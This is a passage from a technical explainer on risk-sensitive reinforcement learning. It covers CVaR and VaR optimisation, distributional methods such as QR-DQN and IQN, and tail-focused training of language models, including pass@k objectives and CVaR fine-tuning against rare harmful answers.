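Finding the best policy is hard even with a known model. Mannor and Tsitsiklis proved in 2011 that maximising the mean return subject to a limit on its variance is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in time polynomial in the size of the problem. A simple example suggests why. Suppose a fair coin flip determines whether the agent immediately receives a reward of K or is given a list of whole numbers, each of which it can collect as a reward or skip. The variance can be zero only if some of the numbers add up to exactly K, and deciding whether they do is the subset-sum problem, which is also NP-hard.

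Gradient methods avoid this difficulty by searching only for a local optimum. With a penalty of 0.02 times the variance, A scores 50 and C scores 46.1. Mixing them adds variance, so an agent that starts by choosing A in less than about 30% of episodes moves towards C despite its lower score.

### Local optima and memory

CVaR has local optima of the same kind. At α = 0.4, always choosing C has a CVaR of 45 and always choosing A has a CVaR of 50. Between them, the CVaR drops to about 31 at p = 0.25, so an agent that starts with p below 0.25 ends up always choosing C. More data would not help, because the exact gradient also points towards C. Training from several starting points and comparing the resulting policies may find the better one.

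A policy that depends only on the current state may also miss the best behaviour, as in the three-room example. At α = 0.5, the best CVaR there is 80, but to reach it the agent has to remember its reward from the first room. An agent that can't remember it and gambles in the last room with probability g has a CVaR of 50 + 20g, which is at most 70.

Tamar and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, but they used a Markov policy for Tetris and found the results useful. Their gradient formula also holds for policies that depend on the history, so a designer can add the reward collected so far to the network's input. In the three-room example, the network can then represent the policy with a CVaR of 80, although training may still find a different one.

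## Learning the full return distribution

Policy gradients for VaR and CVaR learn from whole episodes, few of which fall in the tail. Distributional reinforcement learning instead learns a return distribution for every state and action, and can update it after every step, as Q-learning does with the mean. An agent can then calculate any criterion from these distributions. But picking the action with the best VaR or CVaR in each state doesn't generally give the best VaR or CVaR for the whole episode (see the section on exponential utility).

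### Two ways to store a distribution

Let Z(s, a) be the random return from taking action a in state s and following a fixed policy afterwards. The distributional Bellman equation is

Z(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Z(S′, A′)

where S′ and A′ are the random next state and action, and the equals sign means that both sides have the same distribution. To calculate the right-hand side, one mixes the distributions of the possible next states and actions according to their probabilities, multiplies every return by γ and adds the reward. For a fixed policy, each sweep multiplies the largest error by at most γ, if the error is the average distance between quantiles. If the agent also switches to the action with the best mean, the distributions may never settle, because two actions can have the same mean but different distributions.

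The number of possible returns can grow exponentially with the number of steps, so a program has to approximate the distribution. C51, which Bellemare and colleagues introduced in 2017, fixes a set of possible returns, or bins, and learns their probabilities. Suppose the bins are at 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100, and the agent receives a reward of 5 before following policy C, which returns 90 with probability 0.8 and otherwise 0. Without discounting, the new returns are 95 and 5, which aren't bins. C51 splits the probability of each between the two nearest bins so that the mean stays the same. The 0.2 at 5 becomes 0.16 at 0 and 0.04 at 25, and the 0.8 at 95 becomes 0.16 at 75 and 0.64 at 100. This keeps the mean at 77 but raises the variance from 1,296 to 1,396. The designer also has to know the range of possible returns in advance.

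QR-DQN (2018) learns N quantiles of the return, each with a fixed probability of 1/N, so it doesn't need a preset range of returns. *Implicit Quantile Networks for Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Dabney, Ostrovski and colleagues, 2018) introduced IQN, a neural network that takes any level between 0 and 1 as an input and outputs the corresponding quantile. Separately learned quantiles can end up out of order, and *Quantile Q-Learning* (2025) mentions later versions that enforce the order.

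### One quantile update

With N = 5, the quantiles are at levels 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. After a reward r, the learner forms five targets by multiplying each quantile of the next state's chosen action by γ and adding r. It then compares every old estimate θᵢ with all five targets. Under the pinball loss, the update is

θᵢ ← θᵢ + η [ τᵢ − (share of targets below θᵢ) ]

where τᵢ is the level and η is the step size. If the reward is again 5 and policy C follows, the targets are 5, 95, 95, 95 and 95. With η = 10, one update changes the estimates as follows.

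| Level | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old estimate | 20 | 40 | 60 | 80 | 100 |
| Share of targets below it | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 |
| New estimate | 19 | 41 | 63 | 85 | 99 |

The lowest estimate moves towards 5 and the other four towards 95. QR-DQN and IQN use a version of this loss that is smooth near zero. IQN also draws the levels at random for each update instead of using a fixed set.

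### How accurate N quantiles are

For a fixed policy and known transition probabilities, the only error comes from squeezing each distribution into N quantiles. Marthe and colleagues bound this error for tasks with H steps. If the return has a range of width W, storing it as N quantiles shifts the quantiles by at most W/(2N) on average. Adding rewards and mixing next states never enlarges an existing error, so the total after H steps is at most H times this. If each reward has a range of width Δ, then W is at most HΔ, and the error is at most

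H²Δ / (2N)

The error in CVaR can be 1/α times as large, and VaR has no such bound.

Marthe and colleagues tested the bound on a chain of 70 steps, each giving a reward of 0 or 1 with equal probability. The return is a whole number from 0 to 70, so they could calculate its exact distribution for comparison. With 1,000 quantiles, the error grew with the square of the number of steps, as predicted, and the bound on the distribution's error was about twice the actual error.

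The bound on CVaR is much looser. At α = 0.1 it is 24.5 after 70 steps, and guaranteeing an error of at most 1 would take 24,500 quantiles. In the experiment, the CVaR error also grew quadratically, but Marthe and colleagues had to rescale the bound by a factor of 5 to compare the trends.

### Choosing actions by their low quantiles

To estimate an action's CVaR, the agent averages its lowest αN quantiles. In the update example, the estimates settle at 5, 95, 95, 95 and 95. At α = 0.4, the lowest two average 50, which is the exact CVaR. With IQN, the agent draws levels at random between 0 and α (Dabney and colleagues used 32 draws) and averages the network's outputs. The agent then takes the action with the highest average, and the learner uses the same rule to choose the next action when it forms targets.

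This greedy rule applies the same α in every state, although the tail of the return distribution may include nearly all the episodes that pass through one state and none that pass through another. Lim and Malik (2022) showed in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Policies* that the rule can converge to a policy that is optimal for neither static nor nested CVaR.

A small addition to Hau and colleagues' two-state example produces this. The agent first chooses between receiving 2 for certain and continuing. If it continues, it reaches s₁ or s₂ with equal probability. In s₁, action a₁ gives −50 with probability 0.4 and 100 otherwise, while a₂ gives 0. In s₂, the agent receives 10. At α = 0.75, the plans score as follows.

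| Plan | Static CVaR | Nested CVaR |
|---|---|---|
| Take the certain 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Continue, and take a₁ in s₁ | 0 | 13.3 |
| Continue, and take a₂ in s₁ | 3.3 | 3.3 |

In s₁ the greedy rule picks a₁, which has a CVaR of 20 there. The learned return distribution for continuing from the start is therefore based on taking a₁ in s₁, and its CVaR is 0. The agent instead takes the guaranteed return of 2, which isn't the best plan under either criterion.

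The rule can also make a good policy worse. If the agent starts with the third plan, a greedy update switches it to a₁ in s₁, and the static CVaR falls from 3.3 to 0. The rule also picks the wrong action in s₁ when the risk measure is VaR at α = 0.25. *Is Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Properly Resolved?* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proved that existing methods of this kind guarantee neither an optimal policy nor an improvement in the risk measure.

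The rule was still popular because it takes only a small change to existing code. *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (2026) lists five papers from 2018 to 2024 that use it.

### Tracking a threshold

Lim and Malik's correction is to track the return the agent still needs to reach a threshold z. The target starts at z, and after each reward the agent subtracts that reward and divides by γ. In each state, it uses the learned distribution to choose the action whose return falls short of the current target by the least on average. Lim and Malik report better CVaR policies on synthetic and real data.

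This corrects how the agent acts, but the learned distributions still depend only on the state and action. In the three-room example, the agent should take the certain 50 in the last room if the first room gave 50, and gamble if it gave nothing. The return distributions of the two actions in the last room are the same in both cases, so the method can choose correctly between them. In earlier rooms, though, a single stored distribution has to cover both later choices.

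Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, add the information to the state itself, so that the learner stores a separate distribution for each amount collected. They call the added variable the stock, c. After a reward r, it becomes

c′ = (c + r) / γ

The stock is the remaining goal with its sign reversed, so an agent with a goal of 100 starts with a stock of −100. At every step, the stock plus the future return equals the starting stock plus the whole episode's return, apart from a factor that depends only on time. The agent can therefore judge an action by the distribution of c + Z(s, c, a), where c is the current stock and Z(s, c, a) is the random future return after taking action a in state s. A version of value iteration based on this picks the action whose distribution scores best, then passes that action's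 return distribution back to the previous state.

### Which criteria the stock makes possible

Without a stock, the mean and exponential utility are the only continuous criteria that a recursion can maximise exactly. With a stock, the translation property is no longer necessary, because the state records past rewards. Ávila Pires and colleagues show that a criterion must still satisfy a weak form of independence and, if rewards are discounted, that multiplying every outcome by γ must not reverse a ranking. These conditions are also sufficient when the number of steps is limited. For discounted tasks without a limit, their guarantee also requires that the scores of two return distributions differ by at most a fixed multiple of the average distance between their quantiles.

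The next table applies these results to criteria of the form E[f(x)], where x is the starting stock plus the return.

| Criterion | f(x) | Limited steps, no discounting | Limited steps, discounting | No limit, discounting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | x | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Mean deficit below a target | min(x, 0) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Distance from a target | −\|x\| | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Squared distance from a target | −x² | Yes | Yes | No guarantee |
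| Probability of exceeding a target | 1 if x > 0, otherwise 0 | Yes | Yes | Can fail |
| Exponential utility, λ < 0 | −exp(λx) | Yes | No | No |

CVaR isn't in the table because it violates independence, but a designer can get it indirectly from the mean deficit by searching over starting stocks, as in the earlier search over z. A designer can get VaR the same way from the probability of exceeding a target, if the number of steps is limited.

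Maximizing the probability of exceeding a target return can fail when there is no time limit. Suppose the agent can either wait for no reward or take a reward of 1 and end the task, and the criterion is the probability that the return is above 0. Waiting once and then taking the reward scores the same as taking it now. A policy computed recursively may therefore wait at every step and never collect the reward.

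These criteria depend more on the stock than on the distribution. Ávila Pires and colleagues prove that a learner could optimise nearly all of them by maximising ordinary expected return on the same enlarged state. Without discounting, the reward for each step would be f(c′) − f(c), the change in utility. One exception is the criterion that scores a policy 1 if its return is certain not to be negative and 0 otherwise. No reward can express this criterion, but distributional dynamic programming can optimise it when the number of steps is limited and there is no discounting. Learned distributions also let a designer evaluate the same policy by several criteria without new training.

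### Experiments with the stock

Ávila Pires and colleagues built a neural-network agent, DηN, by adding the stock to QR-DQN's input. Most of their tests asked it to produce a particular return. On a four-by-four grid, requests between −8 and 7 led to average returns within 0.15 of the target. In Pong, with episodes cut to 25 seconds, a single trained agent could win or lose by roughly the requested discounted score:

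| Requested | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 | −2 | −4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average obtained | 2.26 | 1.90 | 0.88 | −0.23 | −1.03 | −2.06 | −3.97 |

The researchers think the agent missed the target of 4 because too little of its training data was useful for such high scores. The Pong results also depended on rewriting the stocks in recorded data. Changing the stock doesn't affect the game, so one recorded move can teach the agent what to do at many stocks.

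Only one experiment tested CVaR. It used another small grid, where a safe cell gave a reward of 1 and a risky cell gave 3. To reach the risky cell, the agent had to cross a cell that gave a penalty of 2 half the time. One trained agent handled every risk level by changing its starting stock. At small α it went to the safe cell, and as α rose it chose the risky cell more often.

This is weak evidence of protection against bad outcomes. With γ = 0.997, the shortest risky route returns 0.988 if the agent incurs the cost, and the safe route returns 0.994. A cautious agent therefore gives up about one point of mean return to gain 0.006 in the worst case. In some episodes the agent's return was 0, which is worse than either route. Estimation errors had led it to predict no deficit for any action, so it moved at random.

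### Mean return and tail performance

The best-known successes of distributional agents are gains in mean return. In 2018, Dabney and colleagues compared several agents on 57 Atari games, with scores given as percentages of a human baseline. The baseline agent, DQN, is Q-learning with a neural network. Rainbow combines C51 with several other improvements.

| Agent | Median score over 57 games |
|---|---|
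| DQN | 79% |
| C51 | 178% |
| QR-DQN | 193% |
| IQN | 218% |
| Rainbow | 230% |

All five chose actions by their estimated mean, so the results don't show the effect of risk aversion. The gains may arise because predicting many quantiles gives the network more to learn from. Dabney and colleagues expected IQN to do about as well as DQN if it used only one random quantile level per update, but on six games it scored about three times as high in the long run.

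They also tried the greedy risk-sensitive rule on those six games. Risk-averse agents scored much higher than the ordinary IQN agent on Asterix and Assault, but the one using CVaR at α = 0.1 did somewhat worse on Qbert and Space Invaders. A risk-seeking agent did significantly worse than the ordinary one on three games. These were also average scores, so they don't show whether risk aversion improved the worst episodes. Dabney and colleagues suggest that risk aversion may have helped because a cautious agent stays alive longer, which often leads to more points.

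Hau and colleagues measured the tail when they tested VaR on seven small tasks, and the greedy rule did worse than maximising the mean on three of them.

More recent work targets the static criterion directly. *Risk-sensitive actor-critic with static spectral risk measures* (Moghimi and Ku, 2026) covers weighted averages of quantiles, such as CVaR or a mix of the mean and CVaR. Its method adds the discounted reward collected so far and the current discount γᵗ to the state. It alternates between improving the policy for a fixed risk-averse utility function and recalculating that function from the quantiles of the policy's return. The method is related to the policy iteration in their earlier paper, *Beyond CVaR* (2025), but works with actor-critic methods and can also learn from recorded data alone.

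Moghimi and Ku report that their algorithms consistently outperform existing risk-sensitive methods. Their tests include trading an asset whose price tends to return to its average, and control tasks with random penalties. In one control task, each step above a speed limit has a 0.1 probability of a 70-point penalty. This also lowers the mean return by 7 points for each such step, so an agent that slows down may improve its mean return as well as its tail.

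The alternation can also stop at a local optimum, just as a search over z can settle on policy C at α = 0.4 even though policy A has the higher CVaR.

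## Tail criteria in the training of language models

Developers of language models use tail criteria at both ends of the distribution. The upper tail matters most when a system can try several answers and keep the best, and the lower tail when a rare bad answer could do serious harm.

### Prompts, answers and scores

In reinforcement learning for a language model, each episode starts with a prompt. The state is the prompt plus the text written so far, and each action adds a token, which is a word or part of a word. A program scores the complete answer, either by checking it directly, as with the result of a maths problem, or by using a reward model, a second network that predicts which answers people prefer. There is usually no other reward and no discounting, so the return is the score. *Optimizing Language Models for Inference Time Objectives using Reinforcement Learning* (Tang and colleagues,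 2025) describes the usual objective as the mean score over prompts and sampled answers.

When a language model receives reward only at the end of an episode, its remaining goal doesn't change during the episode, so it doesn't need to track that goal as tail criteria otherwise require. Training for a tail criterion then mostly means changing the weight each answer gets in the policy gradient. GRPO, a common method for maximizing the mean, samples a group of answers to each prompt and weights each answer by how far its score is above or below the group's average.

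### The best of k answers

For a system that samples k answers and keeps the best, a natural criterion is the expected highest score, or max@k. All k answers fall below the u-quantile with probability uᵏ, whose rate of change is kuᵏ⁻¹. Therefore

max@k = ∫₀¹ k uᵏ⁻¹ q_u du

The expected best result of several attempts is a distortion measure whose weights increase towards the best outcomes. With two attempts, policy B (100 with probability 0.92, otherwise −300) scores 97.4, policy C scores 86.4 and policy A scores 50. Policy B scores highest because its loss counts only if it occurs in both attempts.

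When answers are simply right or wrong, max@k is called pass@k. If each answer is right with probability p, all k are wrong with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

By the chain rule, its gradient is

∇pass@k = k(1 − p)ᵏ⁻¹ ∇p

For a single prompt, training for pass@k therefore pushes the model in the same direction as ordinary training, but with a different strength. At k = 8, the weights are as follows:

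| Chance of a right answer, p | pass@8 | Weight on ∇p |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.57 | 3.83 |
| 0.9 | 0.99999999 | 0.0000008 |

The harder prompt has nearly five million times the weight of the easier one. Ordinary training gives every prompt a weight of 1, and pass@8 training gives a prompt that weight when p is about 0.26.

The criterion suits tasks where a program can check whether an answer is correct, such as writing code that has reliable tests. If the scorer is unreliable, the highest-scoring of many answers is often one whose score is too high.

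### Earlier risk-seeking searches

Researchers used the upper tail in searches for a single good result before they applied it to language models. In 2021, Petersen and colleagues applied it to symbolic regression, the task of finding a formula that fits data. A network generates a formula one symbol at a time and receives a reward based on how well the formula fits. Only the best formula matters, so they maximised the average reward of the top fraction of formulas, using the CVaR gradient with the upper tail in place of the lower one. They reported that this method recovered more of the benchmark formulas than maximising the mean reward.

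DeepMind's AlphaTensor, published in 2022, searched for ways to multiply matrices using as few scalar multiplications as possible. Its network predicted quantiles of the return, and the search rated each position by the average of the predicted quantiles above the 75% level. For four-by-four matrices in arithmetic modulo 2, it found a method with 47 multiplications, two fewer than applying Strassen's method twice.

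### Estimating the gradient from a group of answers

Walder and Karkhanis (2025), in *Pass@K Policy Optimization*, estimate pass@k and its gradient from a group of n answers, where n can be larger than k. Any k of the n answers are as good a sample as any other, so they average over all possible subsets of size k. If c answers are right, the estimate of pass@k is one minus the fraction of subsets that contain only wrong answers:

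1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. For graded scores, one can sort the answers and count how many subsets each answer wins. With four answers and k = 2 there are six pairs. From lowest to highest, the answers are the best in 0, 1, 2 and 3 pairs, so their scores get weights of 0, 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2.

The gradient also requires a credit for each answer. In the PKPO method, this is the average amount by which adding the answer to k − 1 others raises the best score in the group. If one of four answers is right and k = 2, the right answer gets a credit of 1 and the wrong ones get 0. The credit is never negative, so PKPO never directly makes a bad answer less likely.

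*On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (Takashiro, Nishimori et al., 2026) fixes this by comparing the groups of k that contain an answer with the groups of k that don't. In the example, the right answer is in a third of the pairs that contain a given wrong answer and in two-thirds of the pairs that don't, so the wrong answer's credit is 1/3 − 2/3 = −1/3. The right answer's credit is still 1, so the four credits add up to zero, as they always do with this method. Both methods estimate the gradient correctly on average, but using the groups without the answer as a baseline reduces the noise.

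Takashiro and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Math-7B with k = 2 and tested them on five maths benchmarks. Average pass@256 was 5.2% higher than with PKPO for Qwen and 2.4% higher for Llama. An approximate measure of gradient noise on Llama was 77% lower by the end of training. GRPO remained competitive when the test allowed only a few attempts.

### Losses in single-answer accuracy

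Walder and Karkhanis tested two models on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems. The next table shows the models' scores, in percent, after training for a single answer and after training for the best of eight.

| Model | Training objective | pass@1 | pass@8 | pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-9B | pass@1 | 22.2 | 37.1 | 42.6 |
| Gemma2-9B | pass@8 | 20.7 | 42.6 | 48.4 |
| Llama3.1-8B | pass@1 | 51.2 | 55.4 | 56.8 |
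| Llama3.1-8B | pass@8 | 48.6 | 59.0 | 61.9 |

Training for pass@8 improved results with many attempts but lowered pass@1 by 1.5 points for Gemma and 2.5 for Llama. The drop matters when users see only one answer, or when no program can check which answer is right.

Barakat, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training*, attribute the loss to all prompts sharing the same network. The two objectives push the model in the same direction on any one prompt, but an update that helps with one prompt can hurt another. Suppose half the prompts have p = 0.1 and half have p = 0.9, and an update changes these to 0.12 and 0.87. Average pass@1 falls from 50% to 49.5%, but average pass@8 rises from 78.5% to 82.0%. Training for pass@8 favours this update because the drop on the easy prompts barely affects pass@8.

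A small update for pass@k lowers pass@1 when the gradients of pass@k and pass@1, averaged over prompts, have a negative dot product. This can happen only if some prompts' gradients point against the average pass@1 gradient and pass@k gives those prompts enough extra weight. A larger k worsens the conflict if those prompts are the hard ones, but extra weight on hard prompts does not cause it if their gradients agree with the average.

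To test this, Barakat and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct for pass@8 in five runs and evaluated it on 500 other problems. Over 500 training steps, pass@8 rose from 83.8% to 85.5%, while pass@1 fell from 70.1% to 67.7%. The gradients of the two objectives were slightly aligned at the start but conflicted at every later checkpoint.

They also measured gradients in two larger models and found that the gradients of hard prompts tended to point against the average. They used only prompts that the models nearly always or almost never solved. Leaving out the prompts in between could change how strong the conflict appears, because pass@k gives many of them substantial weight.

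One possible remedy is to lower k during training. Walder and Karkhanis report that this improved both pass@1 and pass@k. The higher k encourages the model to explore at first by rewarding the upper tail, and the lower k then trains it to give its best answer at the first attempt.

### Exponential utility with positive λ

Some researchers use a risk-seeking criterion to help the model explore, even if users will see only one answer. Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models*, replace the mean score for each prompt with exponential utility, (1/λ) log E[exp(λX)], where λ is positive. Their method, RS-GRPO, changes only the credit that GRPO gives each answer, which becomes

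(1/λ) [ exp(λx) / (average of exp(λx) over the group) − 1 ]

where x is the answer's score.

For right-or-wrong answers, the weight on ∇p is

(exp(λ) − 1) / ( λ [1 + p(exp(λ) − 1)] )

With λ = 2, this weight is 1.95 at p = 0.1 and 0.47 at p = 0.9. The harder prompt gets about four times the weight of the easier one, and this ratio stays below nine however large λ is. Under pass@8, the ratio is nearly five million. RS-GRPO therefore keeps learning from prompts that the model usually solves. Some pass@k methods get no signal from such prompts, because when fewer than k answers in a group are wrong, every subset of k answers contains a correct one.

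In a simple experiment that illustrates the exploration problem, an agent chooses among 100 actions with fixed rewards. The best action gives 1, but the agent starts out strongly favouring one that gives 0.6. Ordinary training and training with λ below 4 both settled on the 0.6 action, while training with λ of 4 or more reached the best one. Because the rewards are fixed, the same final policy is best under every criterion, and only the path of learning differs. Jiang and colleagues also prove that beyond some value of λ, increasing it further slows learning, because each update raises the probability of the best action by less.

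They then trained five language models and tested them on six maths benchmarks. The next table shows average pass@1 and pass@32, in percent, for three of the models.

| Model | Before training | GRPO | RS-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 6.7 and 30.5 | 21.4 and 37.5 | 21.3 and 42.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 4.9 and 28.7 | 26.6 and 45.3 | 28.6 and 48.3 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 14.8 and 38.4 | 27.7 and 48.1 | 30.3 and 53.1 |

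RS-GRPO raised pass@32 by three to five points over GRPO without a noticeable loss in pass@1. Jiang and colleagues write that it generally matches other pass@k methods on pass@32 and beats them on pass@1. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B with the same training data, though, two of those methods scored higher than RS-GRPO on pass@32, at 49.8% and 51.0%, but lower on pass@1. Jiang and colleagues tested PKPO only on the smallest model, where its pass@1 was 16.7%, well below GRPO's. They attribute this to PKPO's lack of negative credits.

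Five of the six benchmarks have only 30 or 40 problems, so differences of a point or two are weak evidence. Jiang and colleagues recommend λ = 2 as a compromise between the two measures.

### Whether training adds new abilities

A higher pass@1 doesn't show that a model has learned to solve new problems, because training may only make it more likely to give answers it could already find. One test is to compare the trained model with the original when both have many attempts.

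Ordinary training often fails this test. With more than 256 attempts, three of the five models that Jiang and colleagues trained with GRPO solved fewer problems than before training. When trained with RS-GRPO, these three did better than the original models. The other two, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B-Instruct, still did worse after RS-GRPO than before training when allowed many attempts. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, the Llama model's pass@32 was 89.6% before training, 78.4% after GRPO and 83.8% after RS-GRPO.

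Even an improvement measured over 1,024 attempts per problem doesn't settle whether training created a new ability. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts on average has a 36% chance of failing all 1,024. If training raises its success rate to one in twenty, the problem looks newly solved, although the original model could already solve it occasionally. Whether to call this a new ability is partly a matter of definition, but the higher success rate is useful in practice.

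The models trained in these experiments have at most about nine billion parameters, and most of the tests are in mathematics. It is unclear how much the results apply to larger models or to tasks whose answers cannot be checked automatically.

### Training against rare bad answers

A developer concerned about harmful answers can apply CVaR to the lower tail of the scores. In *Risk-Averse Finetuning of Large Language Models*, Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues (2024) did this with the older models GPT-2 and GPT-J to reduce rare but serious cases of toxic or negative text. They reported that their method did better than ordinary fine-tuning, both across all prompts and on the toxic ones.

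In *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) calculate CVaR over the possible answers to each prompt and then average over prompts. The score includes a penalty for moving away from the original model. They use the maximisation formula for CVaR. A small network, trained together with the language model, predicts a suitable threshold z for each prompt and risk level. The language model also receives α as an input, so a developer can change the level of caution without retraining.

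The main experiments used Pythia-70M, a very small model. The tasks included avoiding harmful answers and completing film reviews in a positive tone. The next table gives the CVaR of each task's score at two risk levels. One model used the new method and trained on levels from 0.1 to 0.9, excluding 0.2 and 0.8. The other two used Chaudhary and colleagues' method, each at a single level.

| Training | Safety, α = 0.2 | Safety, α = 0.8 | Reviews, α = 0.2 | Reviews, α = 0.8 |
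|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 0.1 | 8.48 | 9.14 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| Fixed at 0.9 | 5.57 | 8.74 | 0.29 | 0.89 |
| One model for all levels | 8.54 | 9.19 | 0.67 | 0.90 |

On the safety task, the model trained at 0.1 scored higher than the model trained at 0.9 even at α = 0.8, so caution did not visibly reduce performance by this measure. On the reviews, it scored lower at α = 0.8, but the standard deviation across training runs was about 0.25, so only the larger differences there are informative. The single model performs about as well as separate models trained for each level, so its main advantage is convenience.

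The lowest α used in training was 0.1, which covers the worst tenth of answers. A harmful answer that occurs once in 10,000 attempts makes up only a thousandth of that tail. A smaller α would give it more weight, but training would need many more samples to find such answers. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that no accepted procedure exists for choosing α. They recommend that developers of high-stakes systems let users choose α only from a tested range.

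The problem of flat tails also recurs when answers are scored only as right or wrong. At α = 0.1, a prompt has a CVaR of 0 and provides no gradient unless the model answers it correctly more than 90% of the time. The hard prompts that pass@k training emphasises therefore contribute nothing to lower-tail training.

### Risk over answers, prompts and reward models

A developer who asks for a good CVaR also has to specify which source of randomness it covers. Suppose answers score 0 or 1. Model X always fails on a tenth of prompts and always succeeds on the rest, while Model Y has a 10% chance of failing on every prompt. Both have a mean score of 0.9, but CVaR at α = 0.1 can rank either model higher, depending on which source is chosen.

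| What CVaR covers | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to each prompt, then the average over prompts | 0.9 | 0 |
| Prompts, using the mean score for each one | 0 | 0.9 |
| All answers to all prompts together | 0 | 0 |

The first version, which Liu and colleagues use, rewards consistency on each prompt but lets good results on some prompts make up for failure on others. The second protects users whose prompts the model handles badly, for example because they write in a less common language, but doesn't account for the risk of getting a bad answer by chance. The third covers both kinds of failure without distinguishing between them. An algorithm that ranks a mixed batch of answers and trains on the worst ones optimises the third version, even if its stated objective is the first.

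All three versions treat the scores as correct, but a reward model only estimates what people want. If it gives a harmful answer a high score, that answer won't be in the lower tail, and CVaR over answers won't discourage it. Liu and colleagues warn that training may exploit such errors. They also scored the outputs with a separate language model, which gave broadly similar results, but they leave human evaluation to future work.

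To guard against errors in the reward model, a developer can apply CVaR across several reward models. For example, the developer can train ten on different samples of human judgements and calculate the language model's mean score under each. If all ten are equally plausible, CVaR at α = 0.1 is the lowest of these means. A language model that scores 0.9 under every reward model then ranks above one that scores 1 under nine of them and 0 under the tenth, although both average 0.9. This works only if the reward models disagree about a harmful answer, because the lowest mean doesn't reveal an error that all ten share.
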